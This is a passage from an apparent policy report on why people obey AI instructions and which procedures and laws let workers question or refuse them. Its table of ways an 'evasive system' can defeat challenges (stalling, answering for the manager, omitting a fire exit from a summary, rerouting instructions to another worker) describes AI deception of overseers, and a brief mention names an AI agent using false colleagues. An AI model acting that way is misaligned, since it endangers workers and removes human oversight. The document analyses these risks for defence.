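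Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) reports that the researchers were surprised when participants followed a robot that had made mistakes, because people in earlier simulations had not trusted such a robot. They suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. In further versions of the experiment, participants stopped following the robot only if it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some went the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* also reports the researchers' doubts that participants may have known they were in no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

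People were less obedient when there was no emergency. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared how people responded to commands from a human experimenter and a robot one. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% obeyed a human in a lab coat and 46% obeyed the robot, a Nao with a very unthreatening body and voice. Some participants argued with the robot and then reluctantly did as it asked. Others assumed it had malfunctioned, or treated a person as the real authority.

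Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared a robot with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half the participants continued a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect from the robot's body or from how autonomous it seemed, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority might matter more. They had given the robot that status by putting it in charge, much as a deployer puts a directing system in charge of a shop.

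### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would obey a language model when obeying cost them money and achieved nothing. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to press the button only after a minus sign changed to a plus sign, which happened after 12 seconds. Anyone who followed the rule gave up at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it didn't harm anyone.

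The researchers told some of the 977 American participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the others that another participant had. The source made almost no difference, with 64.3% following ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% following the human's.

Suri and colleagues attribute rule-following to respect for rules as such, incentives, social expectations, and concern for other people. In the coins task, incentives favoured breaking the rule and nobody else was affected, so only respect for rules and social expectations could explain why people followed it. Participants were more likely to comply if they thought others would comply, or would disapprove of those who didn't. They also adjusted their behaviour more to these expectations if they felt close to whoever had set the rule, whether human or AI. A deployer might therefore get more obedience by giving its system a friendly manner, although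 the experiment didn't test whether closeness causes compliance.

The result is weaker evidence of obedience to AI than it looks from the percentages. In both groups, the rule reached participants through the researchers' own instructions, so they may have been obeying the researchers. The stakes were also small, and someone who gives up $1.20 to follow a pointless rule might still refuse to shred a stranger's papers. But the experiment shows that many people will follow an instruction without a reason or a threat, and that attributing it to software doesn't necessarily make them more suspicious.

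### Encouragement to cheat

People also follow dishonest advice from a machine when doing so earns them money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Higher reported numbers earned more, up to £3 for a six, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small language model by current standards, generated the rest.

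| What participants read, without being told its source | Average reported roll |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.98 |
| AI text encouraging honesty | 4.00 |
| Human text encouraging honesty | 3.92 |
| AI text encouraging lying | 4.59 |
| Human text encouraging lying | 4.58 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, so people exaggerated by about 0.5 without advice and 1.1 after the AI encouraged them to lie. Encouraging honesty had no measurable effect. Telling participants that the text came from an AI didn't help either, as reports still averaged 4.61 after dishonest advice. This experiment gives no sign that requiring a directing system to identify itself as an AI would make people more careful about dishonest suggestions, though the requirement may be worthwhile for other reasons.

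Leib and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible for the number they reported, on a scale from 0 (only themselves) to 100 (only the adviser). Among those who knew the source of the advice, the average was about 28 for AI advice and 27 for human advice. Those advised by AI accepted most of the responsibility but assigned some of it to a text generator, which could not be held accountable.

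The advice in that experiment was a text that participants could ignore. *When Humans Obey AI* tested something closer to an instruction by having a chatbot based on GPT-4o act as the experimenter and tell people to cheat at a die-roll task. The researchers had developed a ten-item questionnaire, the Obedience to Artificial Intelligence Scale, to measure how far someone sees AI as a legitimate authority and defers to it. People with higher scores cheated more. In the wider project of six studies and 972 people, high scorers also tended to be less critical when using AI and more inclined to attribute human qualities to it.

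The researchers distinguish people who obey out of submission from those who obey in order to dominate or exploit others. An operator in the second group may understand that an instruction is dishonest and welcome it as an excuse, so better explanations would not stop them. The correlation helps predict who will obey an AI, but it doesn't establish that a human experimenter would have caused less cheating.

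### Advice that people follow only in part

Most recent experiments concern advice rather than instructions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another person, and some had no discussion. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

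Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but its advice had no clear effect on how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that the AI put little pressure on participants. It endorsed the participant's actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted to each participant. A system that directs people and has a sales target might have much less reason to adapt, so we can't tell from this experiment how people respond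 to an AI that insists.

When an AI gives a definite recommendation, people often move some of the way towards it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which about 37% of the difference between two AI models' recommendations appeared in participants' final portfolios. If one model had recommended putting 60% of the money in shares and the other 40%, the portfolios would have differed by about seven percentage points. Participants combined the advice with their own judgment instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. Many instructions, such as one to shred a contract, don't allow this compromise because a person can only carry them out or refuse.

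AI advice can also affect people who never asked for it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, in which some patients had access to a chatbot. The chatbot almost always added warnings when it discussed medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. This slant carried over into clinical decisions. The trial suggests that checking by a professional may not remove a system's bias if the system has already influenced what the professional hears.

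### What explanations do

An operator who gets a reason for an instruction can judge whether the reason is good, but may also find the instruction more convincing just because it comes with one. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) separated an AI's answers from its explanations. The researchers gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers, which the researchers had chosen to contradict the usual view in 12 of the dilemmas.

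One group heard these answers from the other people on a video call, who all worked for the researchers. A second group heard them from a supposed AI, and a third heard the same AI add a sentence or two about an ethical principle. The AI was actually a researcher playing recorded messages in a robotic voice.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave only answers influenced them significantly less. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means closer agreement, the averages were 1.23 for the AI with reasons, 1.12 for the human majority and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. The reasons were general statements of principle, which participants could not test.

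People often only pretended to agree with the human majority. In that group, 56% of the answers people spoke aloud differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. The low figures suggest that people weren't pretending, but a low figure alone doesn't show that they changed their minds, because the figure was lowest for the AI that people mostly disregarded. The experiment did not test whether any change lasted.

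Studies of questions with right and wrong answers show the same danger. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, so the problem may be worse now than in 2021.

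Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), proposing that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

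Suppose an AI system tells a warehouse worker to send back a pallet of 60 boxes, which would take an hour to inspect. If the system's explanation is "our quality model rates this pallet as poor", the worker may feel reassured but still has to open all 60 boxes to check. If the explanation is that the third box in the top row is leaking, the worker can look at that box in a few seconds. In the decision model described earlier, the second explanation reduces the effort of questioning the instruction enough to make a check worthwhile.

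Even if the operator checks a reason and finds it true, it may not justify the instruction. One leaking box doesn't prove that the other 59 should go back, and the controller at Überlingen was right about the crossing traffic, but that didn't justify his instruction. The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. Reasons make people more willing to act, but they improve decisions only if the operator can check them against something other than the system's own account.

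An older experiment suggests that bare commands may be less effective than people assume. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, notes that 65% of participants continued to the 450-volt maximum in the basic version. The experimenter had four set replies for anyone who hesitated, starting with "Please continue". Robbins cites Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam's observation that only the last reply, which told participants they had no choice, was a direct order, and that nobody continued after hearing it.

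The comparison isn't quite fair, because people heard the last reply only if they had already resisted the others. But it fits the finding that an AI had less influence when it gave no reasons. An operator may stop and think when given a terse instruction to do something unpleasant, but may not if the instruction comes with a false but plausible reason.

### Why people let a bad instruction pass

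Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to stop looking for other evidence. It can lead an operator to carry out a wrong instruction, or to ignore a danger because the system hasn't flagged it. A shop assistant might walk past a wet floor because mopping isn't on the task list.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) showed a related effect using questions that an AI model almost always answered wrongly. The AI's advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know the answer, even though they could earn money by being accurate. This matters for operators because they usually think "I don't know whether this is safe" before they ask a question. The paper also describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate but more confident. Neither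 incentives nor time pressure eliminated this effect.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a language model whose answers included plausible false information. Participants who relied on the model least took care to understand the task before they started, while those who relied on it most tended to skip this step, copy whole paragraphs and accept false information even after hesitating over it. An operator who receives one step at a time may have no opportunity to understand the task first, however careful they are.

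Time pressure also discourages questions, which may help explain why everyone followed the robot in the staged fire. Many jobs involve milder time pressure. A picker who must scan an item every 20 seconds can obey an odd instruction but may not have time to question it. This pressure is easier to remove than that of a real emergency, because the deployer sets the pace.

As people lose skill, they find it harder to check a machine's instructions. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that some software engineering students who relied heavily on AI felt they lacked the knowledge to do parts of the work themselves. They also described shame at their reliance, and frustration when the AI was confidently wrong and made them doubt what they knew. These are the students' own impressions, and some may never have had the missing knowledge. Experienced workers start with more skill,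 but years of following a system could also leave them unable to do parts of their work, as the pilots of Air France 447 found when the autopilot disconnected.

Fear of a penalty is almost absent from these experiments. One of Venerina's participants said the AI had little influence on them because "what is AI going to do to me?", and added that a crowd might judge them. Luna's staff had more to fear, because Luna watched them on camera and eventually recommended dismissing one of them. Workers whose pay depends on a rating have even more reason to keep their doubts to themselves. They may follow an instruction they know is wrong, which looks like automation bias but needs a different remedy.

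Operators may also assume that somebody else has checked the instruction. Participants in a university laboratory can reasonably expect the researchers to keep them safe. A new employee may assume that the company tested the system before using it, while the manager may expect the employee to object if anything looks wrong. Each is then relying on a check that the other has not made. A deployer can prevent this only by deciding who checks what and telling both of them.

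### Refusing sound instructions

People can also question machines too much. Leib and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software. Venerina and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which people avoided an algorithm's advice even though it predicted better than humans on average. In the pension experiment, people who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better than the recommended one changed it as much as others did, but less of the change followed the advice. The most serious error of this kind was at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew descended against a correct TCAS instruction.

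The share of instructions that people follow cannot distinguish good judgment from blind trust or general suspicion. Suppose three operators each receive 200 sound instructions and 10 harmful ones:

| Operator | Sound instructions refused | Harmful instructions refused | Share of all instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 30% at random | 60 | 3 | 70% |
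| Checks anything odd | 10 | 7 | 92% |

The operator who refuses at random seems the most independent but stops only three harmful instructions and also refuses 60 sound ones. The operator who checks anything odd stops seven harmful instructions and looks almost as obedient as the one who stops none. A deployer that rewards high compliance may therefore discourage the operator who checks, whom it needs most, and training that simply tells staff to distrust the system could lead a careful operator to refuse at random.

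Several of the experiments described here measured only one side of this. Every participant in the coins task faced a pointless rule, so the results can't show whether the same people would have treated a useful rule differently. The maintainer who refused an AI agent's false colleagues in 2026 made a good decision, but one case doesn't show how many honest requests such a person would also refuse.

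### From the laboratory to paid workers and soldiers

The experiments suggest only that many people will follow a machine's instruction about as readily as a person's when doing so is easy, harmless or profitable. Workplaces differ from laboratories in ways that could make people either more or less obedient.

Workers usually have more to lose by refusing than study participants do. Someone who abandons an online study loses a few pounds, while an employee may lose a month's rent. Workers also receive many more instructions. A participant in the coins task saw one rule once, for 20 seconds, whereas a picker may receive hundreds of correct instructions before a wrong one, and by then be tired and used to complying. Laboratory studies therefore probably underestimate obedience at work, at least for instructions that don't seem dangerous.

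But workers know their jobs and can learn a system's faults. The café staff in Stockholm could catch Mona's mistake with the eggs because they knew their own kitchen. They could also talk to one another, which most of the experiments didn't allow. A person doing a single errand for an unknown client has neither advantage, so resembles a laboratory participant more closely than a regular employee does.

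Conclusions about soldiers are much harder to draw. Armies train them to obey quickly, and they may face danger, exhaustion and punishment that no ethical experiment could reproduce. Armies also expect them to refuse some orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* cites a 1956 US Army source for the principle that subordinates should question or even override orders to harm innocent civilians. The staged fire comes closest to their situation, since people had to decide quickly in apparent danger, but its participants had no such duty and no training. A die-roll task cannot show whether a soldier would apply that principle when a headset marks a building as hostile.

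Better evidence would come from testing people during their usual work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people notice planted errors, and how their supervision worsens when they are tired or watching several things at once. A warehouse could occasionally tell pickers to collect an item from a shelf it knows is empty, or to put a heavy box on top of a fragile one, with a supervisor ready to stop them. It could then count how many of these instructions the pickers questioned at the start and end of a shift, and compare that with how many sound instructions they questioned. The company would have to tell staff about the tests in advance and keep the results out of their ratings, or the pickers would learn to watch for tests rather than mistakes.

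## Procedures and legal rights for questioning and refusing instructions

An operator who notices something odd about an instruction may be unable to act on it without time to check, someone to ask, and protection from a penalty. Workplace procedures and laws can provide these. Most new laws on AI at work deal with decisions about workers, such as suspensions and dismissals, but an operator told to do something immediately often gets more help from older workplace safety laws.

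### Six ways to challenge an instruction

Suppose a directing system tells a caretaker at 16:50 to lock the back stairs of an office building at 17:00, but the caretaker thinks the stairs are a fire exit. The table lists the steps the caretaker could take, roughly in the order they become available.

| Means | In this case | What the caretaker needs | How an evasive system can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
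| Ask for a reason | Ask why the stairs must be locked | A few minutes, and an informative answer | It repeats "building policy" until 17:00 |
| Check independently | Read the fire plan on the wall | A fact to check and a source outside the system | It gives no fact that anyone could check |
| Pause | Leave the door unlocked for now | Permission to miss the deadline | It calls the task urgent without explaining why |
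| Refuse | Decline to lock the door | Protection from losing pay or the job | It records the refusal as a missed task |
| Escalate | Phone the building manager | A named person who can cancel the instruction | It answers for the manager, or sends the manager a summary that omits the fire exit |
| Appeal | Contest a bad rating next week | A record, and a reviewer who can change the result | It gives the reviewer a different reason |

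In an emergency, an operator may need to act before asking questions. A caretaker who smells gas, for example, should leave the building first and ask questions from outside. Waiting for an answer is not always safer. A door can stay unlocked for an hour while the caretaker questions an instruction, but a delay in following an instruction to shut off a leaking gas pipe could cause an explosion. The deployer can decide in advance, for each kind of task, what operators should do while they wait for an answer.

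A source is independent only if its information does not come from the directing system. If the caretaker checks the building's app for information about the stairs, but the directing system writes the app's entries, the caretaker is consulting the same system again. The named person also needs the authority to settle the matter. When Luna went offline at Andon Market, the employee on duty could not sell a mug because nobody had authorised them to take payment.

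A system can also bypass a refusal by sending the instruction to someone else. If the caretaker refuses to lock a door, the night cleaner may receive the same message and lock it without having seen the fire plan. To protect the people in the building, a refusal has to block the instruction for everyone until a person has dealt with the objection.

### Stop-work authority

Many companies in dangerous industries already give workers stop-work authority, which allows anyone who believes a job is dangerous to halt it, whatever their rank. Under rules US regulators adopted in 2013, offshore oil and gas companies must allow everyone on a platform to stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, if there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

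Anyone who receives a message to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge must bring the work to a safe halt. Work can restart only after the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger is over, and the company must put that decision in writing. Companies must also train new staff in the procedure and review it at safety meetings.

A worker who reasonably suspects that a job is dangerous can stop it without proving the danger, and someone with more information then has to investigate. A deployer could copy this procedure quite easily. If a caretaker pressed "stop", the system would withdraw the instruction from everyone and alert the building manager, and only the manager could reinstate it. If the system could restart the job itself, it could override the objection with an evasive answer.

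There are few public figures on how often workers use their authority to stop work, and a simple count would be hard to interpret. A site with no stoppages might be very safe, or its workers might be afraid to speak up. Workers who have the authority may not use it. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether their well was sealed, and a pressure reading indicated that it wasn't. Company policy allowed any of them to stop the job, but they accepted a colleague's mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

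On the rig, the explanation removed the doubt that would have led someone to stop the job, so fear of punishment may not have been decisive. An AI system that gives operators false but convincing reasons for its instructions could make stop-work authority useless in the same way, even if the deployer wants operators to use that authority.

Workers who do refuse may have to wait years for a court to support them. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio in 1974, a man fell to his death through a mesh screen high above the factory floor. Two maintenance workers told a superintendent that the screen was unsafe, inspected it with their foreman, complained to the safety director, and contacted the government's safety agency. The next night, the foreman told them to work on the screen anyway. They refused, lost six hours' pay, and received written reprimands.

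In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers from retaliation for refusing a dangerous task. The rule applies when workers reasonably believe the task could kill or seriously injure them, have no reasonable alternative, and have too little time to get the danger removed through the usual official channels. The court noted that the rule did not require employers to pay workers for the work they refused to do.

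The two men had several days to raise their concerns, and they knew that a colleague had died. An operator who sees one step of a plan may have no comparable evidence, especially if the system gives evasive answers. The operator may then be unable to show that their fear was reasonable, as the legal protection requires. A deployer could correct this by treating an unanswered safety question as enough reason to pause.

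### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, has unusually detailed rules on challenging software that manages people. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Most of its rules on these systems also protect self-employed workers, and the rules apply to work done in the EU wherever the company is based.

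The platform must disclose by a worker's first day which automated systems it uses, what kinds of decisions they make or support, and the main factors behind those decisions. It must employ enough people to oversee the systems. These people must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account or end their contract.

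Workers can obtain an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and can discuss the reasons with a contact person. The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay for work, by the day they take effect. A worker can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

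The time limits for review and correction conflict. A platform must correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights within two weeks of making the decision, but a worker who requests a review on day 10 might not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

Several provisions make evasion harder. Courts can order a platform to disclose even confidential evidence, so claiming trade secrecy doesn't guarantee that the platform can withhold it. The platform must also give workers a private channel to talk to one another, which could help couriers discover that they have all received the same implausible explanation. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform must prove it had another reason.

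A directive generally gives workers rights against a private company only once their government has written it into national law. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for doing so, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished public consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect.

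Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law. It suggested that some governments might be waiting in the hope that the EU would weaken the rules, as employers' groups had requested. The European Commission can take late governments to court, which can lead to large fines. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers. However, these fines don't provide couriers with explanations. On the day of the deadline, a Commission vice-president urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

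### The AI Act and the Amsterdam rulings

The EU's AI Act also covers conventional workplaces. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and its employment entry covers systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, and systems that monitor workers or assign them tasks based on their behaviour or traits. A system that simply messaged whichever caretaker was on duty might fall outside this entry, even if its instructions were dangerous.

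Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

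These articles don't require the overseer to be the operator. A company could comply by giving the stop button to an engineer at headquarters while the caretaker has only a "done" button. The stop button would help the caretaker only if they could reach the engineer before 17:00.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes using the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that the Act doesn't give every worker a full sequence of explanation, challenge and review. Workers must also wait for much of what it does provide, because EU lawmakers postponed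 the duties in Articles 14 and 26 for employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies can avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

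In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the court found that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain how it used information such as drivers' fraud-risk scores. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold an explanation altogether.

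The rulings on ride allocation come fairly close to covering the instruction itself, because they concern which journey the software offers to which driver. But the drivers started the cases in 2020, and an explanation that arrives almost three years later can't help them decide whether to accept a particular ride, though it may help them challenge how the system works.

### California's law on dismissals

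California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

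National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer discovers that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding to dismiss them. After any decision that relies primarily on such software, the employee must receive a written notice with contact details for a person who can tell them more. The article says the law takes effect in January 2027, but two other accounts in the same publication say 1 July 2027. The January date probably belongs to a companion law.

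The law could apply to a future dismissal at Andon Market, which is in San Francisco. When Luna recommended dismissing an employee, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, so the company did not rely on Luna alone. Whether it relied primarily on Luna is debatable, because a staff member had already hinted at the outcome and the law doesn't define "primarily". If the law had applied, the lab could easily have corroborated the lateness from clock-in times, but the employee would at least have received a notice explaining Luna's part in the decision.

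The law would not have helped the same employee challenge Luna's instruction to come back to the shop. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill would have covered job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law does prohibit employers from using these systems to violate safety law, which might make some dangerous instructions illegal, but it doesn't give an operator a procedure for stopping one.

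### The ILO's convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it and those of the UK and India abstained.

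The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 at the earliest. Countries that ratify must require platforms to tell workers, before hiring them, about automated systems. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also request a review if the platform withholds their pay, suspends their account or dismisses them.

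These rights are weaker than those in the EU's directive. The convention sets no fixed deadline for a reply, requires review only "as appropriate", and obliges governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Unless national law limits this last duty, platforms could use it as an excuse for evasive answers.

Article 5 is more useful to someone who has just received an instruction. It requires that workers be able to leave a situation without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. They need only inform the platform without delay. The right doesn't depend on whether they are employees or on whether software made the decision.

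### Whether the rights reach a single instruction

Suppose a platform's app tells a cycle courier to ride through an underpass that has begun to flood. The courier suspects that the app doesn't have the latest weather information. Each law in the table is assumed to cover the courier and to be in force where they work.

| Law | What the courier can use at the underpass | What the courier can use later |
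|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | A contact person, if one answers in time | An explanation and a review |
| AI Act | An overseer elsewhere who may be able to cancel the instruction | An explanation, if the effects were significant enough |
| GDPR Article 22 | Usually nothing | Human intervention, if software alone closes the courier's account |
| California's law | Usually nothing | Human corroboration before a dismissal that relies mainly on software |
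| ILO convention | The right to leave imminent and serious danger | A written explanation of a significant adverse decision |

The courier could argue that the directive covers the instruction itself. It defines automated decision-making systems by their significant effects on workers, including effects on their safety and on how the platform organises their assignments. Its introductory text also lists "giving instructions" among the management functions that software increasingly performs. A platform could reply that the choice of road is too minor to count as a significant effect. That would be plausible for most detours, but not for one through a flooded underpass.

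Even if the courier is right, they can't insist on waiting for the explanation before riding on. A courier who receives 40 instructions a day would receive 400 more if the reply took ten working days. The right to an explanation could still be useful against a pattern of instructions, because the directive's introductory text allows workers to request an explanation of a set of decisions. A courier the app repeatedly sends along dangerous roads could challenge all of those routes together.

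EU employees have had a right closer to stop-work authority since long before these laws. Under the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work, employers may not penalise workers for leaving an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Workers who can't reach their superior must also be able to take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from serious and imminent danger, and may not suffer for it unless they were careless or negligent.

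This older directive applies whether or not an instruction counts as a decision, but it covers only urgent physical danger. The caretaker might struggle to use it, because a locked fire exit isn't an imminent danger until a fire starts. The directive wouldn't help someone who doubts an instruction to shred papers or lock out a tenant. In many countries, employees can refuse an unlawful instruction, but they first have to recognise that it is unlawful. None of these laws gives operators a general right to delay carrying out an instruction because the system doesn't explain it.

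### People the rules leave out

Workers directed by similar software may have very different rights. The platform directive protects a courier but not a warehouse picker, because a warehouse that directs its own employees isn't a platform. Wolters Kluwer cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, in which 90% of US managers worked at firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% across the European countries surveyed. The article argues that the ILO convention could become a benchmark for other workplaces, since software's power over workers' livelihoods is why they need an explanation, whether or not the software belongs to a platform. It accepts that different workplaces may justify different safeguards, for example where employees already have a good appeals system.

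People who do single errands are in a weaker position. The directive can apply to one-off tasks and small online jobs, but not to websites that merely advertise work. Whether it covers a marketplace such as RentAHuman may depend on how far the marketplace matches workers with tasks. Even if the directive applied, the platform would have to explain only decisions that its own systems took or supported. If a customer's AI agent wrote the instruction, the worker would need an explanation from the customer, whom they may be unable to identify. The ILO convention also covers platforms that merely "facilitate" work, but only if they use automated decision-making systems, and governments can exclude limited categories of platforms and workers.

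The directive covers only paid work, and its introductory text specifically excludes those who organise volunteers. For example, volunteers stacking sandbags under an AI system's direction during a flood can walk away without losing wages, so they need less protection from penalties. But if the system directs them to block a drain, they still need someone who can confirm that the water won't flow into the next street.

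Soldiers usually can't leave their duties, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes. International law limits soldiers' duty to obey criminal orders, but it doesn't entitle them to an explanation of a lawful order before they act. A soldier who thinks a system has misidentified a school as a barracks therefore depends mainly on the army's own procedures. The army could allow any member of a unit to report such an error directly to an officer who can suspend the attack.

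### When there is no time to object

The strongest objection to these rights is that questioning an instruction can cause harm. A pilot who stops to discuss a TCAS advisory may collide with another aircraft, and a nurse in an emergency can't wait two weeks for a written explanation. Frequent pauses may also endanger people who have planned their work around the instruction. If one contractor stops halfway through a repair, the sprinklers may still be off when the next contractor starts work.

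One response is to let people examine and challenge the system before it is in use, as specialists did with TCAS. The platform directive supports this by requiring platforms to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. Couriers' representatives could insist that the app check flood warnings and that nobody lose pay for refusing to enter an underpass. Self-employed couriers don't have these consultation rights.

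Reviewing instructions in advance works less well for a system with a wide range of tasks, because nobody can list every instruction that a language model might give a caretaker over a year. A deployer could require operators to immediately obey a short list of emergency instructions that it has already tested, with an exception for danger like the one in the TCAS rule. Operators could pause any other instruction.

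Much of the urgency in ordinary work comes from the deployer's own targets. If a picker questions two of 200 instructions and each answer takes five minutes, the company loses ten minutes of a shift. That may be expensive over thousands of shifts, but it is a financial loss, not a safety risk like a collision between two aircraft. A company can't fairly refuse to answer questions because of a pace it set itself.

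Reviewing an instruction afterward works best when the harm is reversible. A platform can restore a courier's rating after a mistaken penalty, but it can't reverse the death of a courier who drowned in a flooded underpass. When an instruction was dangerous, the review has to lead to changes that protect the next person who would receive it. If the platform finds that its app had no flood data for the underpass, it needs to close that route on the map before sending another courier there.

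## Meaningful human control when the human takes the instructions

When a company directs its workers through software, humans aren't necessarily in control of what happens, at least not in the sense people usually mean by "meaningful human control" over AI. The company can still truthfully claim that a human carries out every task.

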